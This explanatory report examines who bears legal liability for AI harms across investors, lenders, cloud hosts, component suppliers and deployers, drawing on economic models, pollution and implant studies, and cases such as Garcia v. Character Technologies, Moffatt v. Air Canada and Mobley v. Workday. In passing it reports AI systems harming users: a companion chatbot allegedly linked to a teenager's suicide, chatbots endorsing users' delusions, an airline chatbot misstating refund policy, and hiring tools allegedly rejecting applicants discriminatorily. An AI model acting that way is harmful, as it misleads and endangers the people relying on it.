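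Victims might find it easier to collect from the investors in a privately held AI laboratory, because a few funds and large companies own much of it and its records identify them. But a fund's own investors also have limited liability. If the fund has already paid out its profits, victims would have to pursue the people and institutions behind it. A backer that expected to be held liable could also invest through a company with no other assets. To work, a proportionate rule would have to cover the investors behind these funds and companies.

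Making investors liable has precedents. California made shareholders proportionately liable for company debts until 1931, and before the 1930s many American bank shareholders faced "double liability". If the bank failed, they could lose their shares and also owe up to the shares' face value. Aldunate and colleagues compared state banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression and found more distress among those whose shareholders had ordinary limited liability. Bank shareholders then were often local people who knew the managers, which is less true of people who hold AI companies through index funds.

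### How a liable lender can make accidents more likely

Lenders are easier to find than scattered shareholders and usually have more money. But in a 1995 paper, the economist Rohan Pitchford showed that making a lender liable for all the harm its borrower causes can increase the risk of an accident.

*Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) sets out the model's three main assumptions: the lender cannot write a contract that specifies every precaution, an accident bankrupts the borrower, and lenders compete, so each charges just enough to cover its expected costs. A liable lender therefore passes its expected damages on to the borrower. The borrower can pay only if there is no accident, so the charge comes entirely out of the reward for avoiding one.

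In this invented example, a developer with no money of its own borrows $20 million to launch a product that will earn $40 million if there is no accident. An accident would leave the developer with nothing and cause $100 million of harm. The chance of an accident is 10%, or 5% if the founders do extra safety work that the lender cannot see and that takes effort worth $0.8 million to them. The table starts with a lender that expects them to do the work.

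| | Lender not liable | Lender liable for all harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's expected damages ($m) | 0 | 5.0 |
| Repayment due if there is no accident ($m) | 21.1 | 26.3 |
| Developer keeps if there is no accident ($m) | 18.9 | 13.7 |
| Value of the safety work to the founders ($m) | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Do they do the work? | Yes | No |
| Chance of an accident | 5% | 10% |

The work is worth 5% of whatever the developer keeps. Once the lender is fully liable, that falls below $0.8 million and the founders stop doing the work. A lender that foresees this will expect $10 million of damages and demand $33.3 million in repayment, which leaves the founders even less to protect. They still launch, because they expect to make $6 million.

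In this example, the founders would keep doing the work as long as the lender was liable for no more than $56 million, and victims would be better compensated than with no lender liability. Pitchford's result therefore supports capping what a lender owes, but it does not show that lenders should owe nothing.

Other economists changed the assumptions and got different results. In work by Anthony Heyes and by Steven Shavell, a liable lender has more reason to check on its borrower, so liability can reduce accidents. In the example, full lender liability backfires when nobody can verify the founders' care. If an audit could prove to the lender that the founders had done the work, they would borrow on the better terms and expect to make $12.2 million after accounting for their effort, compared with $6 million without the audit. They would pay up to $6.2 million for that proof, so full lender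 liability would create a large market for audits.

Dieter Balkenborg, in a 2001 comment on Pitchford's paper, found that the effect of lender liability also depends on bargaining power. A lender with no competitors may take so much of the borrower's profit that the borrower no longer cares whether the business survives. Making that lender liable gives it a reason to let the borrower keep more of the profit, because a careful borrower then saves the lender money. Bellon reports that Marcel Boyer and Jean-Jacques Laffont also found that lender liability could either increase or reduce safety.

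The same logic probably applies to shares. A liable venture fund would demand a larger stake for the same money, so the founders would own less of any success and have less reason to protect it. Founders of a leading laboratory that many funds are competing to invest in are in roughly the position Pitchford described, while a struggling start-up with one interested investor is closer to Balkenborg's case.

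### Pollution rose when parents and lenders became safer

The best-measured evidence comes from two changes to American pollution law. Each change made some backers liable only if they actually controlled a polluter, whereas previously being able to control it was enough.

Akey and Appel studied how *Bestfoods* affected plants' emissions, using federal data on 6,953 parent companies. Before the 1998 ruling, some regional federal courts used the broad test for parent companies and others already used a narrower one, so the ruling reduced parents' exposure only in regions that had used the broad test. Akey and Appel compared how emissions changed in the two groups of regions. They also compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so a parent's change of strategy or a nationwide shift away from a chemical should not explain the result.

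In the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution rose about 5% to 9% at plants whose parent companies had gained protection, relative to other plants. Investments in cleaner production, such as modified equipment, fell 15% to 17%. Output and employment did not change detectably, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they spent less on prevention, not because they produced more.

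Pollution rose most at subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts. This fits the theory of judgment-proof companies, because a parent's liability matters when its subsidiary can't pay for its own clean-up. Investors also seem to have recognized the ruling's value to parent companies, as shares of the most exposed parents gained about 1% around the Supreme Court hearing.

Bellon applied a similar method to lenders. In 1990 the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia ruled in *United States v. Fleet Factors* that a secured lender could owe clean-up costs if it had the "capacity to influence" how a borrower handled its waste. Another appeals court declined to follow that reading, and in 1996 Congress replaced it with a rule that a secured lender could be liable only if it took part in the day-to-day running of the site. The law essentially codified a rule that the Environmental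 Protection Agency had issued in 1992, according to Riker Danzig's *Federal Environmental Law Amended to Codify Lender Protections* (2016).

After 1996, facilities in those three states released 13.7% more pollution on site than if they had followed the trend elsewhere. They were also 17.5% more likely to break an environmental rule, and they did 36.6% less process-related work to reduce pollution. Production did not change, but employment rose by about 2%, which Bellon interprets as firms using workers in place of equipment. Emissions from smokestacks, which Superfund did not cover, stayed the same, whereas a general boom or a relaxed attitude to pollution in the South would probably have raised those too.

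Pitchford's model implies that pollution should have fallen once lenders were protected from liability and could offer cheaper loans. Instead, it rose. The increase was largest at firms that were heavily indebted, close to bankruptcy or handling very toxic chemicals, where a liable lender has the strongest reason to intervene. The most likely explanation is that lenders could inspect the firms they lent to. Bell's *Lender Liability Under CERCLA* discusses environmental audits and liability insurance as options for lenders facing liability claims, and either gives an outsider a reason to inspect the site.

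Bellon had no good data on loans, so the lender study cannot show whether credit became cheaper or which conditions banks dropped. Only three states lost the broad rule, so something else that happened there in the late 1990s could also have affected the result, although the twelve state-level economic and tax measures Bellon checked did not diverge.

### Bankers' wives and small chemical firms

*For Richer, for Poorer*, by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, studies people who ran New England banks between 1867 and 1880. A banker's creditors could once pursue property that his wife brought into the marriage. New state laws protected that property, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Two otherwise similar bankers could therefore have very different amounts to lose, depending on when they married.

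Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital and more often rolled over doubtful loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The comparison is fairly convincing because bankers did not time their weddings around the risk of a bank failure. These managers made the risky decisions themselves, so the evidence is more relevant to the claims against Altman than to those against a distant shareholder.

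The evidence on evasion is less encouraging for extending liability. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examined whether large companies leave dangerous work to small firms that will have few assets when victims sue. Cancer from workplace chemicals can take decades to appear, and by then a small firm may no longer exist. The paper compared industries with different levels of exposure to such hazards and estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. Hazardous industries differ from others in many ways, so this estimate is less reliable than those from the pollution rulings.

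In a newer study, Juyoung Lee and Pratima Bansal found a related pattern among about 7,400 businesses owned by the 67 largest American chemical groups. Each extra layer of companies between the parent and a plant was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. The groups may have put their dirtiest plants in the lowest subsidiaries, or the plants may have become dirtier because they were there, but victims would have trouble collecting damages in either case.

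### How much would carry over to AI?

The pollution results are most relevant to strategic backers. A parent company can order its subsidiary to install a filter, and a backer that helps approve releases may similarly be able to delay a model. A venture fund with one board seat out of nine has less power, and a small shareholder has none.

AI is harder to inspect than land. A bank's consultant can take soil samples and compare them with legal limits, but it is much more difficult to test whether a chatbot will feed a user's delusions over several months of conversation. A backer that cannot test for this can only charge more for funding, as in Pitchford's model. Agreed public tests would therefore make investor liability work better, just as they would help a doctor choose a reliable AI system.

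The threat of liability was also more credible for pollution than it is for AI. Superfund applies without proof of carelessness, a federal agency enforces it, and a polluted site can't be moved. AI investors face only a small chance of liability, because a court would have to accept an untested legal theory. In the hospital example, retraining lowered a fully liable backer's expected bill by $1.05 million. If the backer sees only a one-in-ten chance of being held liable, the saving falls to about $105,000, which would barely cover the audit.

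Many parent companies and banks could also afford the bills. Akey and Appel cite an average of $43 million for cleaning up one of the worst sites. Putting a backer's assets at risk would strengthen incentives much less if an AI failure did many billions of dollars of harm. In several Superfund claims above $1 billion, the polluters went bankrupt and the government recovered only a fraction of the money.

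Evasion might be easier to limit at the top of the AI supply chain than in the chemical industry. Training a leading model takes so much money that a company with no assets cannot do it without a rich backer. Building a product on someone else's model takes much less, so investors worried about liability could leave risky uses such as mental-health chatbots to small integrators, the nearest equivalent to the small chemical firms.

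Which of the two legal tests applies may matter more for AI than whether lenders or shareholders are liable. If investors are liable whenever they could have controlled a decision, those with board seats and veto rights have a reason to use them, but new investors may refuse such rights. If investors are liable only when they took part in the decision, they can keep these rights and avoid liability by not using them. The pollution studies favour the first test, at least for existing plants. They provide less evidence on whether it discourages people from starting companies, and that could be its main drawback for young AI laboratories with little income.

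### Has AI funding changed?

No public evidence shows that the risk of having to pay victims has changed AI investors' due diligence or funding terms. Investors may well ask laboratories more questions about safety than they did a few years ago, but they would have reason to do so even without that risk. A lawsuit, a scandal or a new regulation can destroy the value of their shares even when limited liability protects the rest of their wealth.

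Risk disclosures, such as those in Anthropic's 2026 securities filing, also cannot settle whether liability changes what investors fund. A company that offers shares to the American public has to describe its material risks, including lawsuits. When it discloses product liability risks, it is warning buyers that their shares may lose value. The disclosure would have to discuss claims against the shareholders themselves to suggest that investor liability had changed anything.

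A ruling in *Adams* or *Raine* could provide a better test. If the court let the claims against investors go to trial because the investors had influenced a release date, researchers could compare funds with and without board seats. Funds with seats might start to demand longer testing, or they might give up their seats.

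## Can cloud hosts and component suppliers be held liable, and how would they respond?

In the United States, an injured person can sue a cloud host or a component supplier, such as a developer whose model another company builds into its product, but usually has to prove that the company did more than sell an ordinary input. No court seems to have made a cloud host pay for harm caused by a customer's AI system. The closest case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida let claims proceed against Google, which was both a backer of Character.AI and its cloud host.

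### What Megan Garcia alleged about Google

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, aged 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, as engineers at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into the model's words. Garcia alleged that Google still encouraged them to keep developing the technology, that Shazeer and De Freitas started work on their own company before leaving in November 2021, and that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google.

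In May 2023, Google agreed to provide Character.AI with cloud services, including specialised AI processors, in exchange for a convertible note. In August 2024, Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its model. Google also rehired the founders, hired several other key employees and gave up the note.

The dates weaken parts of this account. The licence followed Sewell's death by about five months, so it cannot have contributed to the death, although it may be evidence of how close the companies were. Garcia also alleged that Character.AI would not have been a product without Google's processors, but the public had been using it on the web for months before the cloud agreement.

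Google replied that it did not make or distribute Character.AI and that the complaint identified no proprietary Google technology in it. Google also argued that investing in a company and selling it services is not aiding and abetting.

### When is a component supplier liable?

Under the Florida rule the judge applied, a component supplier is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations. In the first, the component itself was defective and caused the harm. In the second, the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

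The judge held that Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the chatbot's design, and the judge accepted that this could be a component. The judge cited Google's cloud services as evidence that Google had helped to integrate this component. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner.

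This reasoning is weakest where it relies on cloud services. Processors allow a model to run, but they do not determine how an app uses the model or treats a child. The judge cited an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with a carmaker. The court found that the company had not played a substantial part in integrating the seats into the car, because most components are designed to work inside a finished product. It is hard to see why renting out processors should count as a larger part in integration than designing the seats.

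The component rule is a greater threat to developers than to cloud hosts. In the earlier example of the mental-health chatbot, a laboratory whose model endorses users' delusions may have supplied a defective component. If the model is safe for most purposes and only the mental-health company's changes made it dangerous, the laboratory would not be liable unless it took a substantial part in those changes, perhaps by sending engineers to help. The cloud host supplied working computers and no model, so it would probably not be liable in either case.

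In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman thinks the order suggests that any developer that supplies a model for someone else's product could be strictly liable for the resulting harm. He warns that developers would respond by offering only their own products, which would concentrate the industry. This may overstate the risk, because a claimant would still have to prove that the model was defective or that its developer played a substantial part in integrating it into the product. But a developer with thousands of customers might not want to argue this in court each time one of them is sued.

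### When does helping a customer become aiding and abetting?

Garcia's other theory is that Google knowingly gave substantial help to Character.AI's wrongdoing. A company can be liable under this theory without having supplied a component, but only if it actually knew of the wrongdoing. Being careless or even reckless in failing to notice is not enough.

The order cites two banking cases that show what courts count as actual knowledge. In one, customers' complaints that a bank had ignored warning signs, such as unusual activity on an account, did not establish knowledge. In the other, a Wells Fargo fraud investigator had examined a fraudster's accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was happening. The appeals court held that this could show actual knowledge.

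The judge considered Google more like Wells Fargo because Google employees had researched the dangers of LaMDA and similar models, and internal reports had allegedly described LaMDA's defects. Goldman objects that these concerns dated from 2021, and that the judge could not yet consider what Google or Character.AI had done about them since. If the companies had fixed the problem, or reasonably believed they had, the old reports would be much weaker evidence.

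Courts decide whether assistance is substantial by considering factors such as how much help the defendant gave and for how long, its relationship with the wrongdoer, and its state of mind. Routine business services do not count. The judge found Google's cloud services different because, according to the complaint, Character.AI needed them, and Google offered them only to sophisticated customers and adapted them to Character.AI's needs.

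None of this established that Google was liable, because at this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others against Google continue. The case settled before a jury could decide whether Google's technology was in the chatbot, what Google knew, or whether its services contributed to Sewell's death.

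The judge also let the negligence claims proceed, reasoning that the defendants created a foreseeable risk by releasing Character.AI and could control that risk. She did not separately consider whether Google could control it. That may be the more important question for other cloud hosts, because a host can cut off a customer's service but usually can't change how the customer's chatbot talks.

### Are ordinary cloud services substantial help?

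The main precedent in Google's favour was *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that the companies would be liable only if they had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack. Islamic State had used the platforms in the same way as everyone else, and the recommendation algorithms had treated its posts like any other content.

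The judge in *Garcia* distinguished *Taamneh* because anyone could use Twitter, whereas Google allegedly adapted its services for Character.AI. Two trade associations, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), disputed this distinction in a brief supporting Google's request for an early appeal. They argued that Character.AI had only selected and configured tools from Google's public list, as any business customer does. Under the judge's reasoning, they wrote, Microsoft's cloud service, the payment company Stripe and many others could face lawsuits over products they neither review nor control. They predicted that such companies would become more cautious about whom they serve.

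The associations are probably right about customisation. Almost every large cloud customer chooses its own mix of processors and storage, so few services would count as ordinary if that choice were enough to make a service special. Their warning is less convincing about knowledge, which a claimant must also prove. Google had allegedly studied the technology inside its customer's product before the customer existed. A typical cloud host has done no such research, so it would escape liability for aiding and abetting even if a court considered its help substantial.

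The cases also differ in how closely the defendants were connected to the harm. The platforms in *Taamneh* were far removed from the shooting, while Google's processors allegedly powered the conversations that Garcia blames for her son's death. A court could treat that closer connection as important even if Google sold Character.AI exactly what it sold everyone else.

### What *Cox v. Sony* changes

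In March 2026, the Supreme Court limited a related form of liability. Record companies had sued the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve subscribers whose accounts had repeatedly been flagged for downloading music illegally, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court overturned the verdict because a provider is liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement. Knowing that some customers will infringe does not establish intent, which a claimant can show only by proving that the provider induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

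A service is tailored to infringement only if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026). Internet access clearly has such a use, and so would cloud computing. The firm advises AI companies that their marketing, product design and internal messages could still show that they encouraged infringement.

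*Cox* concerns federal copyright law and does not decide injury cases. The majority was reluctant to expand a form of liability that Congress had not written into the copyright statute. Garcia's claims against Google for aiding and abetting and for supplying a component relied on Florida tort law, which *Cox* does not change. Component-part liability does not require intent.

Judges in injury cases may still borrow the Court's reasoning in *Cox*, which would have a large effect on aiding-and-abetting claims. The judge in *Garcia* asked whether Google had tailored its service to the customer, while a judge following *Cox* would ask whether Google had tailored it to the harmful conduct. A host that designed a computing system especially for a chatbot company could be liable under the *Garcia* test, but not under the *Cox* test unless it had encouraged the harmful conduct.

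All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected to limiting liability to inducement and tailored services. Sotomayor would have left room for aiding and abetting, and warned that internet providers would now have little reason to act against customers who repeatedly infringe. (Congress had offered providers protection from liability if, among other conditions, they adopted a policy of cutting off such customers. A provider that faces almost no liability does not need the protection.)

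### Screening, charging or withdrawing

A cloud host that expects to pay for its customers' accidents can screen them, charge them for the risk or stop serving them. The choice depends on how much the customers are worth to it, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a host makes $200,000 a year from each of 100 chatbot companies, $20 million in total, and must pay $50 million in damages whenever one of them causes a serious accident. Ninety of the companies are careful and each have a 0.1% chance of an accident each year. The other ten are careless and each have a 1% chance. The host expects to pay $9.5 million a year in damages, including $5 million for accidents caused by the careless ten, so it expects to keep $10.5 million.

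*Screening* all 100 customers costs $2 million and reveals which ten are careless. If the host drops those ten, it loses $2 million of income but avoids $5 million in damages, and keeps $11.5 million. It would keep more if it could persuade them to become careful instead.

Real screening would be harder. Curl and Rozenshtein describe American efforts since 2021 to make cloud hosts verify the identity of foreign customers, but checking a customer's identity is much easier than finding out how its chatbot responds to a distressed teenager. A careless customer may also move to a less strict host in another country, which would reduce the first host's liability without making anyone safer.

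*Charging* requires less information, but it does less for safety. Like a backer, a host that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones has to charge every customer for the average risk, which here is an extra $95,000. A careful company then pays $45,000 more than the risk it creates, and a careless one pays $405,000 less. Careful companies may leave first, which would raise the average risk of those that remain and force the host to raise the charge.

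*Withdrawing* makes sense when customers bring in little money compared with the risk. Suppose each of the 100 companies earns the host only $20,000 a year. At the old prices, the host would lose $7.5 million a year if it did nothing and $4.7 million if it screened them and dropped the careless ten. Unless the remaining 90 would each pay about $52,000 more a year, the host is better off refusing all 100. Large laboratories would therefore probably get inspections and tougher contracts, while small companies with risky products would be more likely to lose their supplier.

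### How the law can reward a host for knowing less

The example assumes that the host pays whether or not it knew about the danger. If liability depends on actual knowledge, as it does for aiding and abetting, screening becomes a bad investment. The table shows how much the host would expect to keep each year from its 100 larger customers under four rules.

| When the host is liable | Does not screen ($m) | Screens and drops the careless ten ($m) | Screens and keeps everyone ($m) |
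|---|---|---|---|
| For every accident | 10.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| If it fails to take reasonable care to screen out careless customers | 15.0 | 16.0 | 13.0 |
| If it actually knew the customer was careless | 20.0 | 16.0 | 13.0 |
| If it intended the harm | 20.0 | 16.0 | 18.0 |

Under the first two rules, the host makes the most money by screening its customers and dropping the careless ones. Under the actual-knowledge rule, it makes $4 million more by not screening them. The banking cases follow the same pattern, since the bank that missed the warning signs escaped liability while the one that investigated had to defend itself. The facts that Garcia used against Google also included its decision to withhold LaMDA for safety reasons.

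Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. That doctrine would apply to a host that suspected a particular chatbot was dangerous and avoided confirming it, but not to one that had no suspicions because it never examined any chatbots.

The actual-knowledge rule still has one advantage over a rule like the one in *Cox*. If a researcher or a worried parent warned the host about the ten careless companies, the host would save money by dropping them, because keeping them would cost $5 million in damages and bring in only $2 million. If the host were liable only for harm it intended, it could ignore the warning without becoming liable. It could also run tests without creating evidence of liability, but it would have no legal reason to act on the results.

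A rule that depends on customisation creates a similar problem. If a host's engineer helps a chatbot company set up monitoring or a filter for suicidal messages, a claimant could cite that customisation as substantial assistance. A host worried about this might offer only a standard package and leave the setup to the customer. Standard service does not have to be less safe, since the package could include a good safety filter, but a filter designed for everyone may miss dangers specific to a therapy app.

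### What suppliers of medical-implant materials did

The best evidence on how suppliers react to liability comes from medical implants. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, each of which contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemical company DuPont. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990.

Patients then sued DuPont. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that 1,605 patients and spouses filed 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. It had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the jaw joints. Silicone makers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants.

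In January 1993, DuPont told its customers that it would phase out sales of materials for permanent implants within about a year. It would keep supplying makers of temporary implants, but only under contracts with specific terms for managing its risk. Other large suppliers left too. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of those that stayed demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance and other assets to honour them.

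Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawals with a simple model. A supplier sells a material to implant makers that value it differently, and the most that any of them gains from a unit is worth 1. Without liability, the supplier's best price is 0.5, and half of the potential customers buy. If each unit also brings an expected liability of *l*, the best price is

p = (1 + l) / 2

At *l* = 0.4, the price rises to 0.7 and only 30% of potential customers buy. At *l* = 1 or more, no customer will pay enough to cover the risk, so the supplier leaves the market. If it makes most of its money in other industries, it loses little by leaving and has almost as much reason as before to develop new materials.

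Galasso and Luo measured the effect on implant makers by comparing implant patents with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the failures of those products would not drive the result. The sample contained 46,645 patents in nearly 2,700 technical categories. They classified a category as implants if at least 80% of its patents involved them.

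After 1990, implant categories had about 0.56 fewer patents a year than the expected 1.54, a fall of 36%. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. Applications to sell the riskiest class of implants also fell by about half in the preferred estimate. As the model predicts, patents for the affected materials did not fall, even at DuPont.

The loss of suppliers is the most likely main cause of the fall in American companies' implant patents, rather than patients' fear of implants or implant makers' fear of being sued themselves. Foreign companies that sold implants in the United States faced the same patients and liability law but could more easily buy materials from suppliers abroad, and their implant patents fell much less. The number of implant operations also did not fall detectably compared with other procedures, as it might have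 if patients had become afraid of them.

The study measures innovation rather than injuries, so it cannot show whether patients were safer with fewer new implants. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they call the calculation illustrative and do not fully count the benefit of avoiding failed products. Both highly cited and little-cited patents declined, and companies of every size were affected, though the six largest lost less. This suggests suppliers did not separate safe implants from dangerous ones.

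*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) found a narrower effect when lawsuits targeted device makers themselves. The makers introduced fewer new products in the categories that attracted lawsuits, but the decline did not spread to other categories, and patenting did not slow. Suing a common supplier seems to do wider damage because many products depend on that supplier.

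### How Congress brought the suppliers back

In 1998, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It protects suppliers of raw materials and components for implants if what they supply is not defective and they do not help design, test or produce the implant. Suppliers can ask a court to dismiss a claim early, before years of legal fees build up. DuPont had needed this protection because it spent $40 million defending itself even though existing law already favoured it.

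A year after the Act, Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement in supplies. According to Galasso and Luo, implant patenting by American companies caught up with patenting for other devices after four or five years. Implant patenting did not then rise above that level, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost and not just delayed. The Act may not fully explain the recovery, because implant makers had also found new materials and given their suppliers better indemnities.

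### Is computing power like an implant material?

Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI, and some of the conditions match. A few large companies sell a general-purpose input to many small companies that might go bankrupt after an accident, and neither side can easily predict the harm. Chip makers resemble DuPont most closely, because they usually sell the same chips for many purposes and don't supervise how buyers use them.

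Cloud hosts are less likely than DuPont to withdraw completely, because AI companies are major customers of the large hosts, while implants earned DuPont almost nothing. But a host would lose very little by refusing a few dozen companies that make companion or therapy chatbots, so the closest parallel to the implant shortage would be a shortage of computing power for small, sensitive uses. Some of those companies could move to another host or run a smaller model on their own machines, whereas an implant maker might have needed years to find and test a new material.

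A cloud host also keeps some control after the sale. It can cut off a dangerous chatbot the same day, whereas DuPont could not retrieve a polymer from a patient's jaw. Holding hosts liable for ignoring credible warnings could therefore prevent harm that the same liability could not have prevented at DuPont. This is a reason not to give hosts complete immunity, even if lawmakers want to protect them from the legal costs that drove suppliers out of the implant market.

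The 1998 Act would be an awkward model for AI because a supplier that helps to test an implant can lose its protection. That condition made sense for a chemical company with no expertise in surgery, but it would discourage cloud hosts from testing their customers' chatbots. A host that also develops AI may be better at testing them than a small customer. An exemption for hosts could avoid this problem by protecting those that test a customer's system and act on what they find.

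## What falls on the firms that integrate and deploy AI?

Integrators and deployers decide where and how to use an AI system, and courts can hold them responsible for harm they could have prevented. Their contracts can also leave them paying for faults in a model they did not build and cannot inspect.

### What a deployer controls and what it cannot see

When an employer uses software to screen job applicants, the employer and the software supplier each control part of the outcome. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) lists an employer's options with a supplier such as Workday: the employer can reconfigure features or switch them off, audit the results, overrule individual decisions, or end the contract. The employer can't inspect the supplier's proprietary decision rules or supervise them as they run.

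An integrator has more control, because it writes the standing instructions and filters for its product. But if it rents a model that runs on the developer's servers, it usually can't see the training data or the developer's internal tests. The developer may also update the model, so a chatbot that passed the integrator's tests in March can answer differently in April.

Small deployers may also be unable to detect a fault in their own results. Suppose a screening tool passes 50% of younger applicants and only 40% of older ones. An employer with 50 applicants in each group would expect 25 younger and 20 older applicants to pass. But a tool that treated both groups alike would produce a gap that large by chance about a third of the time. A supplier with 5,000 applicants in each group would almost never see a ten-point gap by chance.

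Testing also costs less when the supplier does it. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. A single $1 million bias test would cost less than $90 per organisation, while separate $10,000 tests would cost $115 million in total, and many would be too small to detect bias. But the supplier can't easily test whether recruiters at a particular company read the low-ranked applications or ignore them.

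### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Which party can prevent harm most cheaply therefore depends on what went wrong. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a rule that depends on whether the system keeps changing after release and whether the fault comes from outside events or from someone manipulating the system.

| Source of the fault | System deployed once | System updated continuously |
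|---|---|---|
| Outside events make its data incomplete or out of date | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| Someone manipulates the system | Deployer liable | Both jointly liable |

One example of a system deployed once is a camera that reads licence plates at a parking garage. If the country changes the design of its plates, the developer should supply an update. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the garage should bear the loss. By contrast, when a chatbot learns from its users, blocking manipulation may require work by both the developer and the deployer.

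The rule is clear for garages but less helpful for most current AI products, which developers update often. Many disputes would fall into the joint category, where a court would still have to divide the loss. The rule also depends heavily on what caused the fault, which the injured person may not be able to discover.

A more basic problem with placing all the liability on the cheapest avoider is that it can discourage other worthwhile precautions. In the earlier hospital example, retraining the model was the best single safeguard, but pharmacist review was still worth adding. If only the developer were liable, the review would be lost unless the developer could pay for it by contract. The principle works best when one company's precaution makes the other's unnecessary.

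### Air Canada and its chatbot

In one well-known case, the deployer was clearly the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. But a page linked from the chatbot's answer gave Air Canada's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights, applied within a week, and did not get the refund.

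In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot's statements to a customer accurate. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

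Air Canada knew its own refund policy and could correct the chatbot, while the software's maker might have known nothing about bereavement fares. The maker was not a party to the case, and the tribunal heard no evidence about who had built the chatbot or how it worked. The decision therefore does not address how a deployer and a supplier should share the loss.

In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. That is too little to change an airline's behaviour unless many customers claim. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and does not bind courts elsewhere. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never supplied a copy of them, so a company with a well-drafted disclaimer might do better.

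### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case concerns whether the supplier can be liable alongside its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

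American employment discrimination laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a software supplier can be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. It makes no difference whether a person or a program carries out that function.

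Most software suppliers would not qualify. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, neither the spreadsheet company nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has taken part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools took part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

The judge tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a supplier knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it do not know that it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. It appeared that nobody would be liable for it unless the supplier counted as an agent. This is a strong safety argument for supplier liability, because the only company that could fix the tool would otherwise have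 no legal reason to do so.

The July 2024 order allowed Mobley's *disparate-impact* claims to continue, which allege that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The judge dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and rejected his theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday did not find candidates for employers. Like the *Garcia* order, this ruling addressed allegations, not evidence.

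The case has grown since then:

- In May 2025 the judge provisionally let the age claim proceed as a *collective action*, which other applicants can choose to join. More than 15,000 have done so.
- In July 2025 she extended it to AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024.
- In March 2026 she held that job applicants, and not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive (2026) reported.
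- In June 2026 she let claims under California law continue because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

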